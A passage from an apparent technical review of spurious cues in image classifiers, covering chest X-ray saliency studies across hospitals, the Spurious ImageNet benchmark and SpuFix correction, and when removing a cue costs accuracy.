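Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, retrained classifiers against a learned monitor of their attribution maps. The monitor, a second network, learned to distinguish the maps from real lung masks, while the classifier learned to produce maps that the monitor classified as real masks. Attribution became more concentrated on the lungs and classification improved. But the training and test images were two halves of the same collection. The researchers had also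 added rotated, flipped and blurred copies to the smaller classes before splitting the collection, so altered copies of a training image could appear in the test set.

Other results suggest that attribution inside the chest is a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each Grad-CAM map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated true from false positives. For the DenseNet-121 network, the AUC was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, where 0.5 is chance.

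They also added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, errors were slightly more likely when the maps were more concentrated. In Hanoi, the relationship reversed, so adding the measure made the detector worse. The study did not correct the networks, but it shows that more attribution inside the chest does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

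Chapagai and colleagues also show that a network can fail at a new hospital for reasons other than a spurious cue. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still separated patients with oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) from those without it, with an AUC above 0.82. But at the decision threshold chosen at the training hospital, it detected only 0.8% of cases, down from 42.4%. Detection fell less for other diseases, and rose for some. Adjusting the threshold may therefore help more than removing a cue, and a study that reports only accuracy cannot show whether the threshold or a spurious cue caused the failure.

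### Hundreds of cues in natural photographs

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful cues, which they define as features that make a classifier predict a class even when its object is absent. For example, a bird feeder alone can make a classifier predict "hummingbird", and graffiti can make it predict "freight car".

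They used a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes. For each class, they multiplied each final activation by its weight for that class to get its contribution to the class score. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these contributions varied most among the class's training images. The score of class k is a constant plus the sum of the components' contributions, α₁, α₂ and so on.

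A person inspected ten components per class. For each component, they saw the five training images with the largest contribution and an image generated to maximise that contribution. The inspection took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet to test other classifiers. It has 75 real photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier's class score separated these photographs from ImageNet test pictures of the object, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

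Their correction, SpuFix, removes only the positive contributions of the spurious components:

corrected score = score − Σ max(α_l, 0)

The correction needs no retraining. If the hummingbird score is 9 and the feeder component contributes 4, the corrected score is 5. If the component contributes −1, the score stays at 9.

SpuFix can be transferred to another classifier without anyone inspecting the images again. The transfer uses a direction in that classifier's weighted activations that varies together with α across the same training images. This direction is calculated like a pattern vector, with α in place of a cue label of 0 or 1.

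| Classifier | Accuracy before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, used to find the cues | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ViT-B, trained only on ImageNet | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet | 86.0% → 85.9% | 0.917 → 0.925 |

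SpuFix improved every classifier in the table, but it helped the original network most. The comparison favours that network because Neuhaus and colleagues used its components to rank the candidate photographs, and SpuFix cut those same components. For ViT-B, pretraining on more images and classes helped far more than SpuFix. Some cues, such as bird feeders, are classes of their own in the larger dataset, so training penalises a network for confusing them with the objects they accompany.

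Retraining has achieved larger improvements on ImageNet than SpuFix, but for far fewer cues. Training with random watermarks reduced the accuracy lost on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 points. This was possible because a program can add a watermark to any picture, but no such edit exists for most of the 322 cues. SpuFix covers many of them with little effort, but strong classifiers keep most of their reliance on them. For VOLO-D5, it closed about a fifth of the gap to a perfect AUC. The two approaches were tested differently, so these figures do not show which would work better on the same cue.

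Larger models that combine images and text also make mistakes because of spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions that such models got wrong for this reason, and the best model answered only 37.9% correctly.

### When removing a cue costs accuracy

A cue may carry information that the core feature lacks. In Alavi's experiment with four planted cues, the standard network classified 99.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only about 73% could be classified correctly from the animals alone. Randomising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 70.9%, but the network could no longer use the cues to classify unclear pictures.

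SpuFix had a similar effect on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which became 0.6 points less accurate. Some of the new errors were on pictures where cropping had removed the object, such as a balance beam or a hockey puck, so the model could only have identified it from the surroundings.

The cue's direction in the activations may also overlap with the core feature's. If the cosine between the two directions is c, projecting out the cue leaves √(1 − c²) of the core feature's signal. Fel and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.44 in a ResNet-50, which would leave 90% of the signal. A cosine of 0.8 would leave 60%.

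Khani and Liang show that removing a cue can reduce accuracy even when the cue adds no information and removing it leaves the core features intact. In their example, the answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features, and the cue is s = z₁ + a · z₂ for some number a. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. This example gives no information about how z₂ affects y.

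Training again finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Without the cue, the model predicts 2z₁. With it, the model predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + a · z₂. The cue makes the model respond to z₂, which never varied in training. For a new example with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the correct answer is 4.

| Relation between the cue and z₂ | Prediction with the cue | Prediction without the cue |
|---|---|---|
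| a = 2 | 4 | 2 |
| a = −2 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the cue hurts in the first case and helps in the second, but nothing in the training example distinguishes the two cases. Khani and Liang also prove that removing the cue may not help even when the data are balanced so that the cue does not predict the label.

A test on CelebA used 1,000 labelled portraits. The network had to detect lipstick from the photograph and a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. The table shows accuracy with and without that input, averaged over 50 runs.

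| Group | Share of portraits | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All portraits | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but average group accuracy (AGA) rose from 73.3% to 77.6%. The value of the correction depends on which people the classifier will be used on. The correction was also milder than those in earlier sections, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs.

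Adding unlabelled images recovered most of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the original model to label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a model without the earrings input on both sets. Overall accuracy rose to 83.2%, while accuracy on people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%. In a test with pairs of digits, the accuracy lost by removing the cue also shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

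### Claims that rest on the same cue

The largest reported gains come from tests that changed only the known cue, such as Fel and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments. Delzer and Bender, in ranking corrections, and Viviano and colleagues, in their X-ray tests, also changed only the known cue and did not add a new hospital.

Several broader claims also depend on such tests. Corbetta and colleagues' evidence that LCRReg works across architectures comes from reversing planted markers. Bassi and colleagues planted geometric shapes to show that ISNet ignores backgrounds, although their tests on external X-rays provide separate evidence. SpuFix carries over to new classifiers, but Neuhaus and colleagues tested it on cues that people had already found and marked for removal.
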